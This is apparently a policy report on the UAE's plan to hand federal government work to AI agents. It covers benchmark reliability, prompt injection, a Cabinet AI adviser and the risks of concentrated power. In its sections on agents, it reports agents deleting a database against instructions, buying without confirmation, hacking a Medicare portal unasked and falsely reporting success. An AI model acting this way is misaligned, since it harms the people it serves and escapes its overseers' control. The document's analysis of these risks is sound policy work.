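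The advisers would probably make the most similar errors if all 32 ran on one model. In tests by He, asking the same models each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy only from 79.6 to 80.5 per cent. Giving each copy a job title might not help either. When He told models that they were experienced econometricians, their accuracy on questions about the direction of an effect fell from 72 to 53 per cent. Real specialisation would require different data, tools or training.

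The formula applies only if several advisers judge the same question. If each covers a different subject, such as health, transport or energy, the benefit of having 32 is that they cover more subjects. In its statement, the Dubai Media Office describes the advisers as specialised but doesn't say whether their subjects overlap. If they don't, ministers should not treat a recommendation as the agreed view of 32 experts, because only one may have examined the main issue.

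### What makes the advice more useful?

Ministers could write down their own view before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations from the AI did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so busy ministers would probably be tempted to skip this step. The Cabinet could require it for major decisions but not for routine agreements.

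For the nursery fines, a minister might write down a prediction that lateness will fall by a third. If the AI predicted a rise, the minister would have a specific disagreement to investigate. Without the note, the minister could easily read the AI's explanation and feel that the answer had been obvious.

Arguing the opposite case also helps. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave people research on the death penalty, which they tended to judge by whether it supported their existing views. Telling them to be fair made little difference, but asking them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias. The Cabinet could have one AI adviser make the best case against each major proposal, preferably an adviser that runs on a different model and hasn't seen the main recommendation.

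How officials phrase their questions to the AI also matters. The models in He's study were right about the direction of an effect 94 per cent of the time when the instructions made them list the ways a policy could work and the other factors that might explain a result, compared with 72 per cent when they were asked a plain question. A standard template for Cabinet questions would cost almost nothing and might improve the advice more than adding advisers would.

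Scoring advisers' predictions would show the government which advisers deserve attention. In the summer Metaculus tournament, the team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind them. Without scores, nobody could have known which ten to use. Scores can also expose overconfidence. In Vivalt's test, GPT-5.1's 80 per cent ranges contained the result only 65 per cent of the time, so a user would know to widen them.

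The government would need many predictions to judge an adviser's accuracy. If an adviser were right 80 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy over 50 yes-or-no forecasts could easily fall anywhere from about 69 to 91 per cent. With 200 forecasts, the range would narrow to about 74 to 86 per cent. At more than 15 resolutions a week, the Cabinet could collect 200 forecasts in a few months, though many could not be checked until later.

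But it could score only some of the advice. If ministers rejected the nursery fines because the AI predicted more lateness, nobody would find out whether the prediction was right. A trial of the fines in a few nurseries would test the prediction, so this advice could be scored too.

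## How reliably can AI agents carry out administrative work?

AI agents now handle many simple requests reliably, but even the best still fail about half the time on some tests that involve many written rules. This is partly because each extra step in a task is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to process a widow's claim for a survivor's pension, from reading the death certificate to setting up the payment. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the claim without error about 82 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it does so only about 36 per cent of the time.

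With an accuracy of *p* per step and *n* steps, the chance of a flawless claim is *p* to the power of *n*.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To complete 99 of every 100 claims without a mistake, the agent would have to get 99.95 per cent of its steps right.

### What checks and retries can fix

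Checks improve these figures a great deal. If a check after each step caught nine in ten mistakes and the agent then corrected them, the agent that is right 95 per cent of the time would complete about 90 per cent of claims without error instead of 36 per cent. If the check caught only half the mistakes, the figure would be 60 per cent.

Checks also raise false alarms. A check that wrongly stopped 2 per cent of correct steps would interrupt about a third of flawless claims, and somebody would have to look at each one. The best checks are simple ones that ordinary software can do, such as confirming that an identity number exists or that a payment matches the pension formula. It is much harder to check whether the agent was right to accept a blurred marriage certificate.

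An agent that succeeds four times in five would succeed at least once in three independent tries 99.2 per cent of the time, but this helps only if something can tell which try worked. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that a retry often produces the same wrong answer, and that agents report success whether or not they have succeeded. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Some steps are also unsafe to repeat. If the first attempt made the payment but lost the confirmation, the second would pay the widow twice.

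### One mistake in a thousand

If agents handled half of the federal government's 308 million yearly digital transactions and made one mistake per thousand, they would make 154,000 mistakes a year, or about 420 a day. Even if only one in 100 of those mistakes did serious harm, that would be 1,540 cases a year.

Whether that is too many depends on how often the present system makes mistakes. If staff and existing software now make three mistakes per thousand, the agents would prevent 308,000 mistakes a year. The government does not appear to have published an error rate for either, and each entity would need to measure its own before handing work to an agent.

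Showing that an agent is this accurate takes many test cases. If a pension office tries an agent on 100 old claims and finds no mistakes, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 claims without a mistake.

### How well do agents do on tests of office work?

The test closest to a government service desk is *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent works for a simulated bank with 698 policy documents. The agent learns about some of its tools only by reading the documents. Sierra, the company behind the test, describes one task in its account *τ-knowledge*, where a customer disputes a payment and also wants a higher credit limit. The two policies interact, so the agent has to act in the right order, and it must later refuse a claim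 that contradicts the rules. It passes only if the bank's database ends up in the right state. An agent in a pension office with decades of overlapping rules would face much the same problem.

EnterpriseOps-Gym, from the software company ServiceNow, tests AI agents on personnel, IT support, email and other office systems. In one task, the agent must prepare for an audit by creating a folder with exactly four documents, giving two auditors access and marking two incidents as resolved. An agent that marks the incidents as closed or adds a fifth file scores zero, according to *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

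Another Artificial Analysis test, described in *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), has 657 tasks across 40 simulated applications. It measures whether agents achieve their objectives and whether they break business rules while doing so. Artificial Analysis publishes the latest results in *AutomationBench-AA*. For legal work, it lists two figures per model, apparently the share of tasks that met every criterion and the share of individual criteria met.

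| Test and model | Looser measure | Stricter measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank service, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% of tasks passed on one try | 20.6% passed four times out of four | Sierra |
| Enterprise systems, Claude Fable 5 | 79% of checks passed | 51% of tasks with every check passed | Artificial Analysis |
| Office applications, Gemini 4 Neon | 94% of objectives achieved | 79.3% achieved without breaking a rule | Artificial Analysis |
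| Legal work, GPT-6.2 Astra | 90.5% of criteria met | 8.1% of tasks with all criteria met | Artificial Analysis |

A pension office should care most about the stricter measures. A correctly calculated pension is no use to a widow if it goes to the wrong bank account, and two widows with identical records should get the same amount.

In the bank results, GPT-5.5 passed all four tries on 20.6 per cent of tasks. If it had had the same 37.4 per cent chance on every task, it would have done so on only about 2 per cent. The figure was higher because it handled some tasks dependably and failed others nearly every time. This is better news than the average suggests, because an office can find out which kinds of claim the agent handles dependably.

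By late 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had raised the best score on the bank test to 51.3 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not among the top three and may not have taken the test. Agents score much higher on simpler service work. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 99.3 per cent on telecoms support, where the agent guides a customer through fixing a phone. The difficulty of finding the right documents explains only part of the difference. When Sierra gave the best agents of March 2026 the right documents, they still passed only about 40 per cent of the bank tasks.

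Progress has been uneven. The best score on the office applications test rose from 48.6 per cent in July to 79.3 per cent after Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November. The best score on the enterprise systems test has hardly changed. Claude Fable 5 still leads Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* with 51.1 per cent, although Artificial Analysis has since tested some versions of GPT-6.2.

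A plateau like that can mean that the work is hard or that some answer keys are wrong. Faulty tests are common. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in an earlier customer service test because the other 24 contained errors. *J-tau* (2026) reports that the same family of tests still includes unsolvable tasks and that its method of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. It also notes that the tests centre on English and that versions in other languages rely mainly on machine translation. An agent that has to read handwritten Arabic certificates may therefore do worse than it did on the tests.

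Agents' success depends as much on the type of work as on the model. In July, agents succeeded on 58 per cent of email tasks in the enterprise test but only 28 per cent of IT support tasks and 26 per cent of personnel tasks, which involve more rules. In the office applications test, they achieved about 60 per cent of the objectives in support and operations but only about a third in finance. The UAE's list of internal operations to convert includes both personnel and finance.

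Long projects are harder still. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* tests models on 91 tasks within four projects, each of which would take an office several weeks and involves large numbers of emails, transcripts and spreadsheets. When the test appeared in June 2026, the best model met every criterion on 3 per cent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered across several documents, a mistake that a busy official would find much harder to spot. Newer models have since overtaken the June leader, but the current ranking only compares models with one another, so it does not show how many tasks they complete perfectly.

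These leaderboards list only AI models, so they can't show whether an ordinary clerk would do better. A clerk in their first week who had to apply 698 policy documents would probably fail many of the bank tasks too.

### Does the agent do the same thing twice?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on customer service and general research tasks, running each task five times. They gave each task a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

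Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task. Some models also gave different results when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. The newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violations across all models were incorrect charges or refunds.

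GPT-5.5 was among the best. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that it scored 79.5 per cent for accuracy and 0.83 for consistency on the 26 sound airline tasks, and broke no rules in about 94 per cent of runs. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that is 90 per cent accurate and fails unpredictably could be a useful assistant, because its user can catch the mistakes, but would be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

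### What have trials in government offices found?

The best-known public-sector trials tested assistants rather than agents. In late 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). That would be nearly two weeks a year, but they estimated the savings themselves and their work was not timed.

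The UK's Department for Business and Trade was more sceptical after its own pilot, which ran over the same months with 1,000 licences. Its evaluators surveyed and interviewed staff, and also ran a small comparison of users and non-users on set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better, and wrote better emails in slightly less time. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse, and they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately than non-users. The department found no robust evidence that saving time had made staff more productive, even though 72 per cent of users were satisfied.

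People can be satisfied and still misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has improved greatly since all three studies, so their results are a poor guide to how much time today's tools save, but they are still good evidence that surveys are the wrong way to measure it.

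No government appears to have published a comparable trial of agents in 2026. A pension office could run one by sending half of its new claims, chosen at random, to an agent and the other half to staff. Officers who did not know who had handled each claim would then recheck a sample from both halves. The office could learn the error rate, the time saved and the cost of checking within a few months.

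### When a document gives the agent orders

Most reliability tests assume that nobody is trying to fool the agent, and Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study. A pension office can't make that assumption, because strangers send it documents. A language model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Someone could hide an instruction in a supporting letter to approve the claim or send out another person's file, and the agent may follow it, whereas a clerk who noticed it would probably report it. Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection.

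The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate this weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time by adapting their attacks to each one. Newer models resist better, but attackers can keep trying. If only one hidden instruction in 1,000 worked, an attacker who sent 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

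It is safer to assume that the agent will sometimes obey and to limit what it can do. The agent that reads the widow's letters could have access to only her file and no power to pay anyone. Separate software could then block any payment that didn't match the contribution records.

### Agents that exceed their authority

Agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Sierra saw milder overstepping in the bank test, where some models did what the customer asked and then added extras, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card. In a pension office, an agent might suspend payments to the widow's son without being asked, because his records looked out of date.

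In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), and apparently nobody had asked it to break in.

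Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised, and that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by how slowly the company had disclosed the breach. The government had learned of the breach only in September. Emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

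The agent did not belong to the Australian government, so a government that used no agents would have been just as exposed. The UAE's Agent Control Tower is meant to audit the government's own agents, and its published description gives no indication that it would detect outside agents. Protection against those depends on the access controls of each portal, including old portals that hold only statistics.

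### Why can a team check less than one agent?

Complicated services will often need several agents. One might read a death certificate, another calculate the pension and a third arrange the payment. Even if each did its own part correctly, the money could still go to the wrong person.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each to meet the first target. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

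Each team had a manager and eight programmers that ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' detection rate for sepsis cases was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they found it. Together, these three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. Agents kept to their assigned parts, which is normally what users want.

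The results were less dramatic on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Teams did 12 to 17 points worse with four of the models but only 3 points worse with Mythos Preview. Missing checks also explained less of the gap. A model that works well in a team on one task may therefore do badly on another.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole team with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, which could change any agent's work. For the pension claim, that agent would follow the case from the certificate to the bank account and could stop the payment.

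Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models, and they chose tasks on which earlier research had found that teams did worse. Pension agents might have a smaller problem, but the remedy is easy enough to adopt before anyone knows whether they do.

### Which tasks can agents take over now?

The evidence supports automating a task when it has few steps, software can check the result, and staff can easily reverse a mistake. It doesn't yet support letting an agent decide alone when the decision depends on many rules or could cost someone their income.

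| Task | What the evidence supports | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Booking appointments, tracking a claim | Full automation | Agents do very well on simple support, and mistakes are easy to undo |
| Renewals with all the data on record | Automation after a test on thousands of cases | Software can check each step |
| Summaries and draft letters | Automation of the draft | An officer reads it before it takes effect |
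| Claims with many interacting rules | The agent prepares the file and an officer decides | The best agents fail about half of the closest tests |
| Payments and tax assessments | Ordinary software calculates and a person approves unusual amounts | Money errors are the most common rule violation |
| Refusing or stopping a benefit | A decision by an officer | A mistake can leave a family without income |
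| Reading outside documents with access to many people's files | No automation in this form | Hidden instructions could expose all the files |

An office would still have to sort the simple cases from the difficult ones. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) observes that many customer service requests are straightforward, but that a meaningful share involves linked goals, conditions or changes to records. Relying on the agent's own confidence to sort them would be risky. When the Princeton researchers compared GPT-5.5's successful runs with its failed ones, the model had been more confident in the successful run 72 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

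Written criteria would probably work better. The pension office could send a claim to an officer if the husband had worked for more than two employers, a document came from abroad, or more than one person claimed the same pension. Ordinary software could check all three conditions before the agent started.

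## Does the programme improve government or concentrate power?

The programme could do both. Agents will probably make routine federal services faster, and a government with 80,000 employees still needs people to cooperate with it. The more immediate danger is that officials could also use the records that speed up a permit to watch or punish the person who holds it, in a country where voters can't remove the people in charge.

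Suppose a hotel worker in Ajman is owed two months' wages. A good agent could take his complaint in Hindi at midnight, check the payroll records and have an order ready for his employer by morning. But most foreign workers need a job to keep their residence permit, and the federal government runs the systems for both permits and wage complaints. If somebody in power decided that people who complained were a nuisance, an agent could also find all of them overnight.

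### The case for moving quickly

Officials mainly argue that agents save time. Mohammad Al Gergawi said in the May speech that Aletihad published that AI gives people "more time for family, more time for entrepreneurship, more time for creativity". The National's editorial *The Mira app is an investment in time itself* (2026) makes the same argument.

If agents saved the public five minutes on each of the 308 million digital transactions of 2025, people would get back about 26 million hours a year, equal to the working hours of about 14,000 full-time employees. That is a little over two hours for each of some 11 million residents, but the hotel worker could gain far more, because two weeks without wages can put him in debt.

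Some UAE authorities already use systems of this kind. The Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation presented one called Eye at a technology fair in 2025. It checks passports, certificates and contracts for all 13 categories of work permit, and approvals that took weeks now take hours, according to Handa, Wang and colleagues, in *The Digital State Project*. They give no error rate, and Handa's company sells relocation services. In the emirate of Abu Dhabi, the Tamm app's AutoGov feature completes renewals and pays what the user owes without a request, according to Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026).

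Businesses would also benefit. A restaurant that pays 30,000 dirhams a month in rent loses about 15,000 if it waits two weeks for its licence. Consultants interviewed in *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) called such delays a hidden cost and thought fast, predictable services would attract investors. Most of them work for firms that sell AI or advice about it, but their point about delays still holds. Al Gergawi's claim that AI can raise productivity by more than 40 per cent "in some sectors" is weaker support, because he cited only "global studies" and did not say that government was one of those sectors.

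According to the Dubai Media Office, AI minister Omar Al Olama warned the May retreat that governments falling behind on agentic AI risk a widening capability gap.

### Why redesign the state around agents?

Luukas Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, spoke at the same retreat. He co-founded an initiative called The Agentic State, and his argument goes well beyond saving time. In outline, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic State*, reason as follows:

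1. Governments are doing their present job badly. Trust and service quality are falling in rich countries, and institutions built for stability cope poorly with shocks.
2. Earlier digital reforms put forms online but left the organisation behind them alone. Designing services by hand is also expensive. Estonia spent millions of euros on services for events such as the birth of a child, and this kind of service still fails people in unusual situations.
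3. Agents can assemble a service around one person's circumstances at almost no extra cost.
4. The big gains therefore come from redesign. Leaders set the outcomes they want, agents work out the steps, and staff deal with the exceptions.
5. Governments may have to make this change if they are to keep delivering what the public needs.

According to a later version of the paper, if governments wait, citizens get frustrated, private companies fill the gaps, and governments end up with systems that others designed for commercial reasons (ComplexDiscovery, *The Agentic State*, 2025). In *The agentic state*, Ionan, a former deputy minister in Ukraine, likewise expects trust to erode slowly as private services pull ahead of public ones.

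The third step is the weakest. Ilves and colleagues illustrate it with a single mother who gives birth outside her home jurisdiction, isn't a citizen and may lose her housing. She needs help more than most people, but her case involves many interacting rules, and today's agents do worst on such cases. The claim of "almost no extra cost" also leaves out the cost of having people check the result. The last step is a forecast, and nobody seems to have shown that a government lost legitimacy because it lacked agents. The forecast is reasonable if people come to expect the same quality of service from a ministry as from their bank.

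Ilves and colleagues attach four conditions: a traceable record of each decision, a way for people to contest or override high-risk decisions, a legally responsible person or institution behind every agent, and published figures on fairness and errors. The UAE has announced something close to the first three but has published no error rates.

Ilves goes further in an interview with Handa and colleagues. He argues that publishing code, training data and decision logs stops suppliers from locking governments in and lets civil society check that a system works as promised. The UAE does not appear to have released any of these for its federal agents. It has adopted Ilves's ambition without much of the openness he relies on to prevent abuse. He also said he was sure that many of his group's ideas about where agents add value would prove wrong, which supports running many small trials more than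 setting a 50 per cent target in advance.

### What critics object to

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, Slovenia's former digital minister, called the UAE's plan "reckless" in the Taipei Times (2026). Their main objections are that an agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that a long chain of automated steps hides the cause, and that the person affected has to prove their innocence.

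In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Its system treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros they didn't owe, some lost their homes, and the authorities took more than 2,000 children into care. A similar fault could do more damage in the UAE, where nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners.

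Ramos and Stojmenova Duh were responding to the April announcement, which promised AI that acts "without human intervention". Part of their case is now out of date, because the November strategy and the December decree-law moved towards human control. Their complaint that the government judges ministries by how fast they adopt AI still applies.

Human rights organisations focus instead on who controls the state. Freedom House gives the UAE a low score because elected officials do not control the government and speech is restricted. In July 2024, a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced 43 people to life in prison after a mass trial of activists and government critics, and the Federal Supreme Court rejected their appeals in March 2025. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International called the trial unfair, partly because the state had already imprisoned many of the defendants for much the same conduct.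 The government says the defendants ran a secret terrorist organisation.

The record on surveillance is also troubling. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to install Pegasus spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist who is now in prison. The group thought the UAE government was probably responsible. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials. Anwar Gargash, then a minister, replied that the country had a cyber capability to protect itself but did not target Americans or friendly countries. In 2021 the foreign ministry called claims that the UAE spied on journalists and private individuals "categorically false".

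All of this happened before the Agentic AI Project or has no known connection to it. No public evidence shows that Mira or FedAI serves the security agencies. The history is relevant to how far residents can rely on promises about data.

### Do the warnings about AI and loyalty apply?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government, and that either can refuse. AI could remove this check on their power if leaders replaced those people with systems loyal to them, if someone built hidden loyalties into the systems, or if a small group had sole access to the most capable ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly warns that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could make existing non-democratic regimes more stable.

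*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over economies and states even if nobody plots to take power and no AI is disloyal. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work. As AI takes over that work, the systems depend less on people, who also become less able to influence them through votes and purchases. For example, a state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have little reason to give its citizens a say.

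| Premise | Does it hold for the federal programme? |
|---|---|
| Leaders need many officials to carry out their orders | Yes, the government still employs about 80,000 people |
| Some officials would refuse an unlawful order | Uncertain |
| AI can replace officials in the work that keeps leaders in power | Mostly not yet; the known agents do office work |
| Few people control the AI | Largely; the executive runs the platform, sets the standards and audits the agents |
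| The state serves people because it needs their work | Only partly true in the UAE even before AI |
| AI weakens people's other means of influence | Citizens have few formal ones to lose, and foreign residents have almost none |

Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber attack, and a procurement agent is far less capable than that. Their argument still applies on a smaller scale, and the number of employees is a poor guide to whether officials can still refuse. The government could keep all 80,000 employees but move those who now approve permits to call centres and inspections, where they would no longer have the power to refuse a permit.

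The UAE only partly fits the theory of Kulveit and colleagues. It has no personal income tax and relied largely on oil for decades, yet it gives its citizens generous housing, health care and education, which shows that a state can look after people whose taxes it doesn't need. It has also given those citizens little say in government, as the theory predicts. Political scientists have argued for years over whether oil wealth causes autocracy, and the UAE alone can't settle the question.

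The UAE's economy depends on foreign workers. They have no vote, but they can leave, so the government has a reason to keep the country attractive to them. If AI did most of their jobs, that reason would weaken. The federal programme could not cause this by itself, because only about one in a hundred of the country's workers are federal employees.

Al Olama and Ilves say that governments must adopt agents or fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, also expect those who resist to lose out, and think this pressure is why people may give up control they would rather keep.

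### Would an official refuse?

Suppose someone ordered the immigration authority to cancel the permits of 5,000 workers who had complained about wages. If 50 officers had to process the cancellations, and each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 92 per cent. If AI agents did the processing and only three people had to approve the change, the chance would be 14 per cent.

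This assumes the officers act independently, but they share a boss and the same fear of losing their jobs. A single refusal may not stop the order, since a manager can give the files to someone else, but the officer who refused is now a witness to it.

The evidence from other countries is mixed. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The Constitutional Court later credited this and citizens' resistance for parliament's quick vote to end martial law. In the Dutch benefits scandal, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in 2017 that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't act. Australian officials also ignored legal advice about Robodebt. Officials often notice that something is wrong, but they need a court, a parliament or a newspaper to make anyone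 listen. In the UAE, these institutions are weak or answer to the same leaders.

Human discretion can be abused. An officer who can refuse an unlawful order can also delay a permit out of prejudice or speed one up for a relative. An AI agent with a complete log could make both kinds of abuse easier to prove, if someone outside the chain of command can read the log.

An AI model might refuse too, if its developer had trained it to reject plainly unlawful instructions. But the government plans to host open models, and whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it to comply. Hosting the models protects the UAE from foreign suppliers, but it also lets the country's own officials remove a possible check on their actions.

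An independent auditor could test all this directly by sending offices and agents fake orders to cancel permits without legal grounds and counting how many they carry out. The government could also publish how often staff overrule an agent and whether staff who frequently do so get promoted.

### Will the records stay within public services?

Governments have broken promises about data under much milder conditions. Singapore said in 2020 that it would use COVID-19 contact-tracing data only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and they had already used it in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime.

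The UAE has fewer barriers because its data protection law exempts government data and the security authorities' files, and official policy is to share records more widely. In 2019, The New York Times described the messaging app ToTok as a spying tool for the UAE government. The telecoms regulator replied that the law prohibited unlawful interception, and one of the app's founders denied the report. The Associated Press found that the sole registered shareholder of the company behind the app was G42, whose companies are now partners in FedAI.

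Agents would make it easier for the state to use data more widely. An investigator who wants to know which hotel workers complained about wages, visited a clinic and sent money abroad in the same month might now have to ask several bodies and spend a week on the work. With linked records, one question could be enough. Supporters' plans for the agentic state would add yet more sensitive data. Ilves and colleagues suggest that governments could learn from "emotion detection in digital interactions", which might help a struggling applicant but would also let the state identify people who were angry with it.

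The zero-trust policy would not prevent this by itself, because access controls enforce whatever rules the government writes, including rules that give security agencies access. Residents would have better evidence if the government published how many times police and security agencies obtained service records each year, and let people see who had opened their files, with delays for active investigations. A law forbidding other uses would help only if a court could enforce it against those agencies.

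### Can good service replace political accountability?

The Tamm app shows how much a government can answer to its users without elections. Its director general, Mohamed Al Askar, told Axios that a resident can report a broken streetlight with a photo, and the responsible entity can't close the case until the resident confirms the repair. Many democracies are less responsive to such complaints. UAE leaders also point to the *majlis*, a traditional gathering where people can petition a ruler in person.

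The hotel worker could get the same quick attention to his complaint, but he can't form a trade union or vote for someone who would change the rules on wages. Good service gives people what the government has decided to offer, but they need political accountability to dispute that decision. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for legitimate administration, because the state also owes people reasons, a chance to take part, and review.

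Supporters could answer that speed and stability matter more to most people than participation, and that parliaments often fail to provide either. Axios attributes the pace of change in the UAE partly to an "all-powerful royal family" that can do what a democracy could not. This is a serious argument if the results are good, but it is hard to know whether they are. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. At that rate, a reported 4 per cent would really be about 3. Officials who report on their own AI agents have a similar incentive to exaggerate, and voters cannot remove them if they do.

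The best test would be a case where service ratings are high but many residents dislike the policy. If the government published the objections and changed course, that would be good evidence that feedback can do some of what elections do. Fixing streetlights is weaker evidence, because the government and the public already both want them fixed.

AI company leaders had a related argument in November 2026. Axios reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge. Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured giving up human free will, and distinguished AI that completes a task from AI that governs society. An agent that renews a permit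 is the first kind. The Cabinet AI Advisor is closer to the second, though ministers still make the decisions.

### What do residents think?

No public survey appears to have asked UAE residents whether they want AI agents to handle their dealings with the federal government. The available figures measure other things. Al Gergawi cited a Microsoft report that puts AI use in the UAE above 70 per cent, the highest in the world, but people who use a chatbot at work may still want a human to decide on their residence permit. Ibrahim reports that the consultancy Mercer found 80 per cent of employees in the Middle East trust their employer to teach them new skills if their jobs change.

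Edelman, a communications firm that has worked for Emirati state bodies, regularly finds that trust in government is higher in the UAE than in almost any other country it surveys. Many residents probably do think well of the government, which has given them safety and efficient services, but a survey can't easily distinguish them from people who are afraid to criticise it.

Researchers can use a list experiment to measure opinions that people may not admit to directly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which. The other half see the same four and a sensitive one, such as "I worry that officials use service records to watch people". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has had to admit it. When researchers tried this in China, they measured support for the Communist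 Party at between 50 and 70 per cent, compared with over 90 per cent in direct questions.

Opinions may also change with experience. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which news of efficiency gains raised people's trust but lowered their sense of control. Both fell sharply once people read that AI decisions could be hard to understand, challenge or reverse. A poll taken soon after Mira opens in March 2027 would therefore mostly measure satisfaction with faster services, such as passport renewal. Repeating the poll a year later, and including people whose applications an agent had helped to refuse, would be more useful.

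## How does the UAE compare with other governments?

Other countries have tried each part of the UAE's programme on a small scale. Romania's prime minister appointed an AI adviser in 2023. In 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign fund gave an AI a vote on its board, and Ukraine released an agent that issues official certificates. No other national government appears to have promised to move half of its work to agents, so the UAE could be the first to do this on a large scale.

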